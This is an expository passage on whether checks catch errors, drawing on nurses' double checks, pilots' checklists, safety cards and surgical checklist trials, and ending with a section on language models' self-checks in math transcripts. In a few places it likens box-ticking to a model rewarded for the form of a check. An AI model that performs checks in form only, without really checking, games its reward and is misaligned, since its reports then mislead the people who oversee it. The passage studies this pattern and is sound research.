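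Westbrook, who argues that hospitals should stop requiring double checks, writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when working alone. This figure apparently refers to each nurse's own performance, so it is compatible with the 11% gain for the pair. Each nurse can catch fewer errors while the two together still catch more than one nurse alone.

It is unclear whether the gain justifies the extra time. Independent double checking took about five minutes longer per set of drugs, and the nurses told the researchers that it was not feasible on a busy ward. Westbrook's case is also based on observations of real wards, where nurses seldom check independently. The trial supports using independent double checking selectively, with experienced nurses and dangerous drugs, more than it supports requiring it everywhere or dropping it. ISMP also recommends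 selective use, but based on the drug, task and patient rather than the nurse's experience.

### Planted errors and natural ones

At the German hospital, a surgical trainee filled in a paper record of each time-out. The 55 time-outs in which nobody challenged the error were as complete as the 65 in which somebody did, and the forms alone would have indicated perfect compliance. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, likewise points out that a record of two nurses completing a drug check doesn't establish that they worked independently or thought about what they were doing.

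The number of errors that checkers report in ordinary work doesn't show how many they miss. A hospital ward that reports few errors may have few to find, or its checkers may be missing most of them. When experimenters plant errors, they know how many there are and can measure what share the checkers catch. Researchers can also plant errors in a language model's reasoning, which doesn't put patients at risk.

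The method's weakness is that the detection rate depends heavily on which errors the experimenters choose. In the experiments above, it ranged from 9% for a wrong dose to 100% for a wrong vial. ISMP calculates that double checks that detect 95% of errors would cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. The same calculation gives 4.6% with the 54% detection rate from the German time-outs, and 6.7% with the 33% rate for the wrong dose. None of these is the true figure for hospitals in general, since nobody knows what mix of errors real checkers face.

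Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. ISMP distinguishes errors that start in one person's head, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as confusing two drugs in similar packages. A second person is unlikely to make the same slip in arithmetic but can confuse the same packages. When a German surgeon misstated a patient's name, the consent form and records still had the right one, so anyone who checked them could have found the discrepancy. If a clerk had put the wrong name on the form, the surgeon would have read it out and it would have matched the form. Natural errors have also usually survived earlier checks, which would tend to remove the obvious ones.

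The frequency of errors probably biases the results in the same direction. Nurses in the 2026 trial had more than one chance to catch an error for every two doses, and nurses who keep finding mistakes have good reason to keep looking. On a real ward, a nurse may check for weeks without finding anything serious. The surgeons planted one error in every 15 time-outs, which is closer to ordinary conditions but still likely far above the natural rate.

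Some differences make errors harder to catch in a simulation than in real care. A nurse in a simulation has never met the patient, so she can't notice that today's dose is very different from yesterday's. The German teams had to object within a minute or so, before the ethics committee's deadline for correcting the error, whereas in real care someone might notice a mistake about an allergy later, when reaching for the antibiotic.

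Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than the rates themselves. If the planted errors were too easy, they were too easy for both single nurses and pairs, so the finding that a second nurse helped with the wrong vial is more likely to hold on a real ward than the 100% figure. A comparison can still mislead if the kind of error favors one method. For example, two nurses may do little better than one when both read the same confusing label, but an experiment that planted only arithmetic errors would not show this.

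## Checking procedures observed at work

Researchers who observe people during normal shifts learn more than experimenters do about how people usually check their work. But without planted errors, the researchers usually can't calculate a detection rate. They can only count the errors that got through or note whether a checker looked at the right switch.

### Double checks on hospital wards

In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. The observers, who had trained in nursing or pharmacy, recorded what each nurse gave and how a second nurse checked it. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared these records with the patients' charts.

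The hospital required an independent double check for most drugs. Under its policy, nurses were not to share any details of the drug with the colleague who would check it. The policy included a flow chart of what each nurse should do. For lower-risk drugs, such as vitamins and skin creams, most nurses could decide whether to ask for a second check.

| | Check mandatory | Check optional |
|---|---|---|
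| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Double-checked in any way | 3,332 (93.5%) | 416 (26.4%) |
| Double-checked independently | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Errors per 100 doses with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of an error with and without a double check, after adjusting for 13 features of the patient, the nurse and the situation. A ratio below 1 means double-checked doses were less likely to contain an error. The error rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except giving a drug at the wrong time.

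Where double checks were mandatory, 92.5% of doses got one that was primed in at least one step, and only 1% got an independent one. An auditor who counted every check involving a second nurse would therefore have recorded 93.5% compliance. Meyer and Rowan called this kind of gap between formal rules and daily work "decoupling".

The policy was detailed, so vague wording doesn't explain the gap, although some nurses may never have read it. The researchers suspected that independent checks on this scale are impractical on a busy ward. Even the checks that nurses did make took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes each, which added up to about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

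The mandatory checks may still have caught some errors. Only 231 of the doses went without a complete double check, so the comparison is imprecise, with an interval running from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher. Nurses also didn't skip checks at random. If they mostly skipped them on doses they found simple, those doses would have had fewer errors anyway, which would hide some of the benefit of checking the others. But if primed checks caught a large share of errors, some sign of it should have appeared in more than 3,000 doses. There were too few independent checks to tell whether they would have done better.

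### When nurses choose to check

Where checking was optional, double-checked doses had fewer errors, mainly because there were fewer wrong-dose errors (17.3 per 100 against 29.0). One explanation is that people check better when the check was requested by choice. A nurse who asks for a second opinion probably has a particular doubt, and a colleague who hears about it knows where to look. In the payoff model, a real check is worth more when an error is more likely, so a few checks on doubtful doses could be worth more than many on undoubted ones. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for an optional check, which fits this explanation.

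The other explanation is that nurses tended to ask for checks at calmer moments, when fewer mistakes happen anyway. They asked for more checks after 18:00 and when they weren't multitasking. The researchers adjusted for both factors, but not for anything they couldn't record, such as how careful a nurse was being that evening.

This selection could bias the result in either direction. If nurses asked for help when they had time to be careful, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of checking. If they asked for help with the doses they were least sure of, the comparison understates the benefit, because those doses would have had more errors than average without a check.

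The study gives some reason to think that chosen checks help, but it is weak evidence that they help more than mandatory ones. The two groups involved different drugs, and those with optional checks rarely required complex calculations. The two intervals are also so wide that, even if double-checking worked equally well in both groups, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 0.89 and 0.71 about 30% of the time.

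Researchers could use a simulation to separate the two explanations. Nurses would say which doses they wanted a colleague to check. The researchers would grant or refuse each request at random, and would also impose checks on some of the other doses. If checks removed more errors from the requested doses than from the others, that would show that nurses were good at choosing what to check. Comparing requested checks with imposed checks on equally difficult doses would show whether the request itself made the second nurse more attentive.

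### Answering a checklist in the cockpit

Airline pilots check aloud on every flight. Usually one pilot flies and the other monitors. The monitoring pilot reads an item from the checklist, such as "landing gear". The flying pilot looks at the indicator lights and gives a set reply ("down, three green"), and then the monitoring pilot looks too. For most routine checklists, the pilots have already set the switches in a fixed order, and they use the checklist to confirm that they set the most important ones correctly.

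Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, studied how closely crews follow these procedures. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every deviation he saw from the written procedures, however small, and whether anyone corrected it.

| Type of deviation | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Using checklists | 194 | 28 (14%) |
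| Monitoring | 391 | 22 (6%) |
| Operating the aircraft | 314 | 111 (35%) |
| Total | 899 | 161 (18%) |

The two pilots made 129 of the corrections, catching 14% of the deviations themselves. Air traffic controllers, flight attendants, aircraft systems and Berman caught the other 32.

Crews averaged 15 deviations per flight, but Dismukes and Berman estimate that this was well under 1% of their opportunities to deviate. At one airline, the checklists alone contained 197 spoken prompts and replies, and pilots could get each of them wrong in several ways.

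The 18% figure is also not quite a detection rate, because some deviations were reasonable, such as delaying a call to listen to a controller, and a pilot may notice a trivial one and let it pass. Earlier researchers had reported that crews caught 36% of errors on ordinary flights and 63% in a flight simulator. Dismukes and Berman attribute their lower figure partly to having counted even very minor deviations and partly to pressures on real flights that simulators don't fully reproduce. If those pressures do lower the rate, checkers may also perform better in simulated hospital wards than in real ones.

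Crews mostly corrected mistakes that soon became obvious. They caught 32 of the 62 failures to set an aircraft system correctly and 10 of the 13 failures to start a checklist. But when a pilot left out a required verification, someone corrected it in only 1 of 113 cases. A missed verification has no visible effect unless what the pilot should have verified is also wrong.

Rank mattered too. Monitoring captains caught 27.9% of the first officer's deviations, while monitoring first officers caught only 12.1% of the captain's. Berman couldn't tell whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or mentioned fewer of those they noticed. In simulator studies, pilots who had let an error pass most often said they had noticed it but thought it too minor to mention. First officers in those studies were also less willing to raise an error that would embarrass the captain. The German surgical teams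 that let a senior surgeon's false statements pass may have been similarly reluctant to speak up.

In 43 cases, a pilot answered a checklist item without looking at it, answered before looking, or said that it was set correctly when it wasn't. For example, one first officer never looked up from the card to the panel overhead, and one captain answered "On" for an air supply that was off. Dismukes and Berman suggest several ways in which this can happen:

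- A pilot who set the switch a minute ago answers from memory. This removes the second look that the checklist is meant to provide, and the pilot may be remembering an earlier flight.
- A pilot looks at the switch but sees what they expect to see, especially if the glance is brief.
- The reply becomes so automatic that hearing the prompt is enough to produce it, and the pilot may not realize that they never looked.

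These explanations are plausible but untested. Berman judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, so he would not have noticed if a pilot faced the right panel but looked elsewhere. He also worked alone, so nobody could compare his judgments with a second observer's.

Berman also saw many spoken checks that came too late to be independent. As an aircraft nears its assigned altitude, the monitoring pilot should call out that there are 1,000 feet to go, just before an automatic chime sounds. On nearly 140 occasions, the pilot left out the call or made it only after hearing the chime. A call made just after the chime uses the right words and may still alert the other pilot, but it no longer protects against a wrongly set chime.

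The wording of a reply can also let a pilot skip part of a check. At one airline, the reply "Checked and On" for the hydraulics covered gauges on one panel and switches on another, and some pilots looked only at the switches. Dismukes and Berman recommend a reply that names each part, such as "Gauges checked and switches on". The longer reply makes the gauges harder to forget, although a pilot could still recite it without looking.

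They also praise a first officer who pointed at each overhead switch while calling it out, much as Japanese railway workers do, and recommend a similar routine for entering a new altitude. Berman's observations can't show whether pointing reduces errors in a cockpit as it did in the railway experiment, because he didn't compare crews who pointed with crews who didn't.

### A setting called out but never made

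On August 20, 2008, Spanair flight 5022 crashed just after takeoff from Madrid, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the movable parts that give the wing enough lift at low speed. The crew had several chances to notice this, according to Spain's official investigation report, CIAIAC's *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2011).

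The crew had taxied out about an hour earlier with the flaps correctly set at 11 degrees, but returned to the stand because a temperature probe was overheating. As they prepared to leave again, the first officer had reached the flaps item on a checklist when the captain asked him to request permission to taxi. They never went back to that item, and they also left the flaps out of the next checklist. Just before takeoff, the first officer read out the final items and said "eleven" for the flaps. The flight recorder showed the flaps at 0 degrees from the start of taxiing until the crash.

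A warning should have sounded when the pilots applied takeoff power with the flaps retracted, but it did not, and CIAIAC could not establish why. The manufacturer recommended testing the warning system before every flight, but Spanair required a test only before the first flight of the day.

*Lift Deficit* (Lacagnina, 2012), a Flight Safety Foundation account of the investigation, quotes the official explanation that people tend to see what they are used to seeing. The first officer was used to doing the final checks almost automatically and was preoccupied with whether the automatic throttle would work. The investigators added that the captain should have compared the answers with the controls. A careless temperament seems an unlikely explanation, since colleagues described the captain as meticulous and strict about procedures.

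The first officer may instead have remembered the setting from the first attempt, when it was 11 degrees. Dismukes and Berman warn about confusing one occasion with another in this way. But both pilots died, so nobody could ask whether the first officer had looked at the indicator.

Something similar had happened in 1988, when the crew of Delta flight 1141 at Dallas–Fort Worth had to hurry their checklists because a controller unexpectedly moved them to the front of the line. When the flight engineer read out the item for the flaps and slats, the first officer promptly replied, "Fifteen, fifteen, green light." The crew had not set the flaps and slats for takeoff, and the aircraft crashed.

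Accidents like these show that a trained pilot can call out a setting that nobody has made, and that the other pilot may not notice. They can't show how often this happens, because investigators study the flights that crash, not those where the crew finds the flaps up at the same point in the checklist, extends them and takes off. The accidents also don't show that speaking the reply did any harm, since the Spanair flight would presumably have ended the same way if the first officer had said nothing.

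Studying more accidents doesn't remove this problem. Dismukes and Berman cite a US government study that found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84% of major airline accidents attributed to crew error over 12 years. Berman saw many of the same lapses on flights that landed safely, which makes that figure much less informative. In a sample of 31 of the flights he observed, 89% of deviations had no visible effect, largely because some other safeguard was working.

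He also saw checklists catch errors, in cases that would not appear in an accident file. On one flight, the captain had forgotten to tune a navigation radio for the landing, and the crew noticed when they reached that item on the approach checklist.

### Safety cards on a building site

In Australia and elsewhere, many companies ask workers to fill in a short risk assessment, often called a "Take 5", just before they start a task. The worker ticks boxes on a card to confirm, for example, that the right equipment is available, then lists the hazards and what will be done about each one.

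*Should We Cut the Cards?* (Havinga, Shire and Rae, 2022) tested the practice on an Australian infrastructure project with about 80 workers. After three months of observation, site managers enforced the cards for two weeks, made them optional, banned them, and made them optional again. A researcher watched the work throughout and talked to the crews.

Before the trial, workers handed in about 100 cards a month. During the enforced period, managers asked for three cards per worker per day, reminded people constantly and offered a site-wide reward for full compliance. Workers handed in an average of 101 cards a day. When the cards became optional, the average fell to 8.7 a day, then rose to 11.0 in the second optional period.

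The reward worked like a form reward for a language model, because workers could earn it with any completed card, whether or not they had looked for hazards. Many had not looked, and workers often filled in cards before they reached their work area. One showed the researcher an entire booklet he had completed in advance. Workers ticked the boxes by their position on the page, and one joked that he could do it blind. In some crews, one person filled in everybody's cards.

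Havinga and colleagues listed the ways in which the cards might improve safety, then looked for evidence of each:

- **Better plans.** The researcher never saw a worker change a plan during or just after filling in a card. Workers did change plans for other reasons, for example after a colleague's comment or on finding that they needed a different tool. They also wrote down precautions they didn't take and took precautions they didn't write down.
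- **More attention to hazards.** The researcher counted signs of attentiveness, such as testing equipment or acting as a lookout for a colleague. The counts fell into the same broad bands whether managers enforced the cards or banned them.
- **Learning.** Experienced workers said that they had learned from mentors, and the cards didn't tell anyone what counted as a hazard. But the trial was too short, and had too few new workers, to test this properly.
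- **Information for managers.** Managers didn't read the cards systematically, and the cards were too inaccurate to be of much use to them.

The evidence on planning is the most convincing. A substantive check has to affect what happens next, and in six months the researcher never saw a card do so, although changes of plan were easy to see. Small adjustments could still have gone unnoticed.

The evidence on attention is weaker. The top band covered anything seen more than 50 times, so the data would not show a rise from 60 to 120. Some of the signs, such as smoking, eating or calling a colleague "mate", also have little to do with noticing hazards. Havinga and colleagues conclude that the cards have no plausible way of improving safety. That is a strong claim to base on one site, especially since they didn't compare accident rates.

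When asked during the trial, no worker said that filling in a card made their own work safer. Some thought the cards were useful for other people, such as beginners, or for riskier jobs, but workers doing those jobs didn't find them helpful either. Workers mainly used the cards to protect themselves against blame. During the ban, one crew filled in cards anyway before a risky, unfamiliar job so that they could show they had been careful. Workers also said it was common to complete or correct a card after an accident, and sometimes to rearrange the site to match. No worker described changing the site because of a card in any other situation.

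This complicates the idea that people check better when they choose to. The crew that filled in cards during the ban did so by choice, for a dangerous job, just as a nurse might ask for help with a doubtful dose. But the crew wanted a record, while the nurse would presumably want to know whether the dose was right. Making a check voluntary removes one reason for empty checking, that somebody demands it, but the fear that investigators will later ask to see the paperwork remains. Havinga and colleagues advise companies to stop using the cards as evidence after accidents.

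### Do checks wear out?

Dismukes and Berman think that pilots' checking habits slowly erode. When a pilot doesn't really look at a switch, it is nearly always in the right position anyway, so nothing goes wrong and the pilot doesn't notice the missed check. The theory is reasonable and fits the incentive argument that real checks become less worthwhile as errors become rarer.

But their own data offer little support for it. Pilots in their first year in a given job and type of aircraft made about as many deviations as those who had been there longer. If repetition gradually made pilots pay less attention to the checks, the longer-serving pilots should have made more. The comparison is a weak test, because the airlines hired only experienced pilots, who could have brought old habits to a new aircraft. Longer service may also have improved pilots' other skills enough to hide some decline in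 their checking.

A related worry is "checklist fatigue", in which people take each checklist less seriously as the number of checklists grows. *No signs of check-list fatigue* (Timm-Holzer, Tschan and colleagues, 2023) looked for it in three Swiss hospitals where surgical teams already held a time-out before each operation. The researchers added a briefing during the operation, in which the surgeon would tell the team how things were going and invite questions. Trained observers rated the time-outs over the nine months before the change and the nine months after it.

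The time-outs got slightly better. Teams covered 97% of the mandatory items after the change, up from 94%, and the average engagement rating rose from 3.78 to 4.04 out of 5. The observers also found the time-outs less rushed and less noisy. In one hospital, where scores were already high, engagement, pace and noise barely changed and the mood became a little worse.

Timm-Holzer and colleagues suggest that the new briefing drew attention to teamwork in general. The training that came with it may also have reminded people why the time-out mattered. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the new briefing, so other changes over the same period could have contributed. The observers knew that the briefing had begun, but did not know that the researchers would use their ratings to look for fatigue.

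The result counts against the view that every additional check weakens the existing ones. It is weaker evidence on whether checks decay with repetition, because the researchers tested adding one briefing over months, not repeating the same time-out for years. They also rated how teams behaved and did not plant errors to see whether teams caught them. The German time-outs were complete even when the teams missed the false statement, so a three-point gain in completeness is little evidence of better detection. The higher engagement is more encouraging, but an engaged team can still miss an error.

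Measuring decay directly would require planting errors for the same people repeatedly over several years. Dismukes and Berman propose a similar test for pilots' regular simulator training. An instructor would quietly ask one pilot to make a deliberate mistake and see whether the other caught it. They intended it to give pilots the feedback that safe flights don't provide. An airline that kept the results would also learn whether its pilots' detection rate was falling, although the feedback itself might slow the decline.

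## Surgical checklists, patient outcomes and the conditions for a working check

Researchers have compared patient outcomes before and after hospitals introduced WHO's surgical checklist. Some found that deaths fell by almost half, while others found no clear change.

The checklist could help patients in two ways. A nurse might notice during the pause that nobody has given the antibiotics, and the team would then give them. Or the hospital might reorganize its work so that patients always get their antibiotics on time, and the team would rarely find anything wrong during the pause. Only the first is error detection, but either could lower death rates, so a drop in deaths doesn't show which one happened.

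### Eight hospitals

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before their hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterward. The eight hospitals ranged from a university center in Seattle to a rural district hospital in Tanzania. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

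Better use of antibiotics explains some of this. Three hospitals changed where they gave antibiotics, and across all eight the share of patients who got them properly rose from 56% to 83%. At one of the poorer hospitals, that share rose from 30% to 96%, while the rate of surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

At another hospital, in a rich country, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though the share of patients for whom teams completed all six measured safety steps stayed at 94%. Better communication may be the reason, as the researchers couldn't measure how well teams carried out the new introductions and briefings. The staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study. The overall result held up when Haynes and colleagues allowed for whether a data collector was in the room, but people can know they are in a study without being watched.

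The results provide very little evidence about whether asking for the patient's name catches a wrong patient. The list of complications did not include operating on the wrong patient or the wrong side, and these errors are too rare to affect a death rate noticeably. Staff could recite the identity check without actually checking and still save lives by giving antibiotics on time.

### The dispute over Ontario

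In July 2010, Ontario's health ministry began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. This was close to rewarding a model for verbalizing a check, whether or not the check catches errors. Hospitals reported using a checklist in 92% of operations that spring and in at least 98% from then on.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, using three months before and three months after each hospital adopted the checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03.

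That interval rules out anything close to a halving of deaths, but it is consistent with a smaller benefit. If the checklist caused the whole drop of 0.06 percentage points, it prevented about 64 deaths in the second period, which would be worthwhile for a cheap procedure, but the drop could also be due to chance.

Lucian Leape, a physician who wrote an editorial published with the study, thought that teams had mostly not used the checklist. *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, a post about the study on the blog The Incidental Economist, quotes him as writing that "gaming is universal" and that whoever handles the paperwork will make sure every box is ticked. Leape also noted that 90% of the hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist had used a standard version unchanged. He took this to mean that they had skipped the team building involved in adapting one.

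Nobody watched the operations in Ontario, so Leape may be right. But 97 of the 101 hospitals had introduced the checklist with an educational program or other special effort, and hospitals that adopted it early, and were presumably keener, did no better than those that adopted it late. Also, if supporters take every good result as evidence that checklists work and every bad one as evidence that nobody used them, no result can count against checklists. To avoid this, researchers have to measure use separately from outcomes.

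Another objection is that Urbach's study stopped too soon. In the published debate *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, two leaders of the eight-hospital study, argued that introducing a checklist across a whole population takes time. They criticized Urbach's analysis for coming only three months after the checklist was introduced.

The second period actually covered the fourth to sixth months of use, and Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods. If the benefits do take years to appear, the checklist also can't have caused such a large fall in the eight-hospital study, which started collecting data in the first week of checklist use.

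Haynes and Gawande make a better point, that there were few deaths to prevent because about 61% of the Ontario patients went home the same day and a fifth had eye surgery. But among patients who stayed in the hospital, deaths fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, a relative drop of about 8%, much the same as for all patients.

In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), a reply to the critics, Urbach and colleagues doubted that the early results were plausible, because the claimed benefit was larger than the combined benefits of the steps on the list. Earlier research had suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. Canadian hospitals had also long required several of the steps, such as marking the site of the operation, so a checklist could add little.

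This argument is strongest for well-equipped hospitals and weaker for hospitals where most patients had not been getting their antibiotics properly. The 2009 results fit that pattern, since deaths at the four hospitals in rich countries fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance. A review of 25 studies, summarized in PSNet's *Postoperative adverse events inconsistently improved*, found that complications fell in poorer settings but apparently not in developed countries.

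Leape and Urbach could both be right. Teams in Ontario may have ticked boxes without doing the checks, and the checks may also be worth less than the early results implied. The Ontario data show that teams can report near-perfect completion with little or no improvement in patient outcomes.

### Recorded checks and observed checks

Studies that compare records with what people do make Leape's account more believable. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared video of 45 gynecological operations in Copenhagen with the patients' electronic records, in which a nurse ticked off each checklist item.

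| Part of the checklist | Items ticked in the record | Items spoken on video |
|---|---|---|
| Before anesthesia | 80% | 40% |
| Time-out before the incision | 95% | 47% |
| Before the patient leaves | 92% | 57% |
| Overall | 89% | 47% |

Every team held a time-out, so a hospital that counted only whether it took place would have recorded 100% compliance. The time-out had eight items, and half of the time-outs took about 40 seconds or less. On average across the three parts of the checklist, about three-quarters of the people present stopped what they were doing.

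Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so the video figures leave out silent checks and include items that were read out without being checked. The gap between the records and the video figures shows that the records are unreliable, but not how many errors the teams would have missed.

Healthcare workers' accounts suggest a similar problem. China has required time-outs since 2010. For *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 328 staff at four hospitals in one city there. Only 45% said that every operation they took part in had a time-out, and only 31% said that the surgeons, anesthesiologists and nurses all stopped working for it. People usually have reason to overstate how well they follow a rule, so the true figures may be lower.

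In the Canadian province of Alberta, hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but auditors found that teams completed it properly in 41% of the operations they observed. According to Healthy Debate's *Safe surgery checklists*, the health service then repeated the audits every month and sent each hospital its results. By 2014, teams were completing the checklist properly more than 90% of the time when auditors were watching, though they may have done so less often when unobserved.

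Some evidence from Alberta also concerns the errors that the identity check is meant to catch. John Kortbeek, who ran surgery in the Calgary area, said surgeons there had operated on the wrong site four times in each of three years, and not once since hospitals introduced the checklist in 2011. Chance is unlikely to explain so sharp a drop. But the hospitals introduced the checklist because of those errors, and hearing about the twelve errors may have been enough to make surgeons more careful.

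### Scotland and Norway

Scotland introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010 with much more support than Ontario had. The checklist was part of a national safety program that trained staff, appointed local leaders and put up charts in operating suites showing how often teams used it. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 6.8 million hospital admissions that included an operation. The death rate fell from 0.76% in 2000 to 0.46% in 2014.

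Most of the fall in the surgical death rate came while hospitals were adopting the checklist. The rate had been almost flat until 2007, then dropped by about 0.07 percentage points a year during adoption and more slowly after that. Ramsay and colleagues estimated that it would have been 0.72% in 2014 if the earlier trend had continued. The death rate did not improve among the 5.8 million admissions without an operation.

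Comparison with the second group makes a general improvement in Scottish hospitals an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out other improvements in surgery during the same years. The program itself also aimed to reduce surgical infections and blood clots. Ramsay and colleagues had no data on how well teams performed the checklist, and they say their study can't establish what caused the fall.

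The study with the best design is *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), a stepped-wedge trial in Norway. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues had five surgical specialties at two hospitals adopt the checklist one after another, in random order. The specialties still waiting for the checklist provide a comparison over the same weeks, which helps separate its effect from background trends.

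Patients had complications in 19.9% of operations before the checklist and 12.4% after. The 12.4% includes operations in which teams used only part of the checklist or none of it. When teams completed all three parts, the complication rate was 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

In the debate, Urbach and Dimick criticized the trial for leaving out patients whose teams hadn't followed the checklist, but including them raises the complication rate only from 11.5% to 12.4%. They also objected that the trial wasn't blinded. The researchers didn't tell clinicians which outcomes they were measuring, but surgeons knew whether they were using the checklist, and surgeons or ward doctors recorded the complications. The trial randomized only five specialties and the analysis did not fully account for this, so the reported confidence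 intervals are probably too narrow.

The 12.4% and 11.5% figures imply that about 15% of the operations without a complete checklist had complications, still well below the original 19.9%. Partial use of the checklist may have helped those patients, but some of the improvement could have come from the training or from something else that changed at the same time.

Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) later reported in *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* that, at the larger hospital, the share of patients given antibiotics before the incision rose from 54.5% to 63.1% and the use of warm-air blankets rose from 35.3% to 42.4%. The checklist covers both antibiotics and keeping patients warm. This is some of the clearest evidence that the checklist can affect what teams do, although it doesn't show whether they caught omissions during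 the pause or had stopped making them.

### What arrived with the checklist

In a before-and-after study, the effect credited to the checklist can include the effects of everything else that changed when it was introduced. Haynes and colleagues also gave each hospital a report on its weak points, and staff received lectures, written materials or direct guidance. In Norway, members of the research team gave advice in the operating rooms, and posters outside showed how often teams used the checklist.

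| Study | Relative fall in deaths | Protection against background trends | What came with the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | 47% | Study lasted under a year | Feedback, teaching, site visits |
| Ontario | 8%, could be chance | Three-month periods, adjusted for month | Public reporting, local teaching |
| Scotland | 37% below the projected trend | Earlier trend, patients without surgery | National safety program |
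| Norway | About a third, could be chance | Random order of adoption | Teaching, advice on site, posted feedback |

Randomizing the order helps account for background trends, but it can't separate the effect of the checklist from that of the training, because every specialty in Norway received both together. A trial would have to give some teams the training without the checklist. Haynes and Gawande discuss the argument that the two are inseparable, and that studies may just be identifying teams that were able to improve. They write "We do not disagree", but add that even motivated teams need tools.

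Comparing operations with and without a completed checklist doesn't solve the problem either. Urbach and colleagues discuss a Dutch hospital where, after the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were 77% lower than before in operations where teams completed it and 57% higher in operations where they didn't use it. Teams probably skipped it in emergencies, when patients were already in danger, since skipping a checklist is unlikely to be that much worse than never having had one. A 2026 audit in Nepal, *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, found that staff had not filled in the checklist for 38% of emergency operations.

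The Norwegian data support the same warning. When teams used no part of the checklist, only 46% of patients got antibiotics before the incision, compared with 54.5% before the checklist existed.

Whole hospitals can differ in this way too. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that finished a voluntary checklist program and didn't fall at the others. Haynes and Gawande see this as evidence that support matters. Urbach and Dimick reply that there was no effect statewide, and that hospitals able to finish a demanding program differ from the rest in many ways.

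### When human checks work

The studies of people suggest six conditions that affect whether a check catches errors. Experiments support some of them, while others are inferences from observation or the incentive argument.

Looking at the thing being checked is the condition with the best experimental support. In the simulation cited by ISMP, second nurses caught a wrong patient far more often when their checklist included an instruction to verify the patient's identifiers. Pointing and calling reduced errors when people called out the signal itself, but not when Shinohara's participants called out a rule. The contrast between signal and rule is partly an inference, because the two tasks were different.

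In the trial that Westbrook describes, a second, independent checker helped experienced nurses, but no pairs made primed checks for comparison. The German surgical teams made only primed checks. Neither experiment directly tested whether priming hides errors, though it is reasonable to think it does.

A substantive check has to affect what happens next, but what makes people act on a discrepancy is less certain. Rank seemed to matter in the cockpit, though the evidence is observational. The Incidental Economist describes a Michigan program in which clinicians who broke infection-control rules had to stop, except in emergencies. Bloodstream infections from catheters fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. The program also included teaching, a supply cart, daily discussions and feedback, so attributing any of the drop to stopping clinicians is an inference.

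There is only weak evidence that people check better when they choose to. The nurses in Sydney may have asked for optional checks at calmer moments, and the crew that chose to fill in safety cards on the Australian building site wanted a record. Optional checks may help when people use them to get a second opinion on something they doubt, but this is an inference.

**How rare errors are.** Under the payoff model, people should check less carefully when they rarely find errors. The nurses in Westbrook's trial, who met planted errors often, caught a larger share of them than the German surgical teams, who met them rarely. This fits the prediction, but the tasks, people and errors also differed. None of these experiments varied how often the same checkers met errors, so this condition also rests on inference.

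When managers count completed checks, people may complete many more of them without checking any better. The clearest example, the safety cards, comes from a planned trial at a single site. The Copenhagen videos show that the count can also be wrong.

Counting detections may work better, but this is still an inference. Auditors in Alberta recorded "good catches", instances when the checklist reminded a team of something it had missed, such as an allergy. These are much closer to what a hospital wants from a check. But without planted errors, the hospital doesn't know how many mistakes the teams missed.

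## What transcripts show: how often a model's written check changes anything

Math benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) come with answer keys, so researchers can often tell from a language model's transcripts which errors it missed, without planting any. They can find the solutions where the model first reached a wrong answer, then see whether its later checking corrected it.

### Finding the first answer

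Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight open models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The problems came from five benchmarks, ranging in difficulty from Math500, on which the best models score above 95%, to the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition exam.

A model often states an answer long before it stops writing. To find these candidate answers, Kang and colleagues numbered the lines of each solution and had a second language model list every line that gave an answer or was one trivial step away from one. The second model didn't have to solve the problem or judge whether an answer was right. Software then compared each candidate with the answer key. Four people reviewed 426 of the extracted candidates and accepted about 94% of them.

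Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection, and sort reflections into five types:

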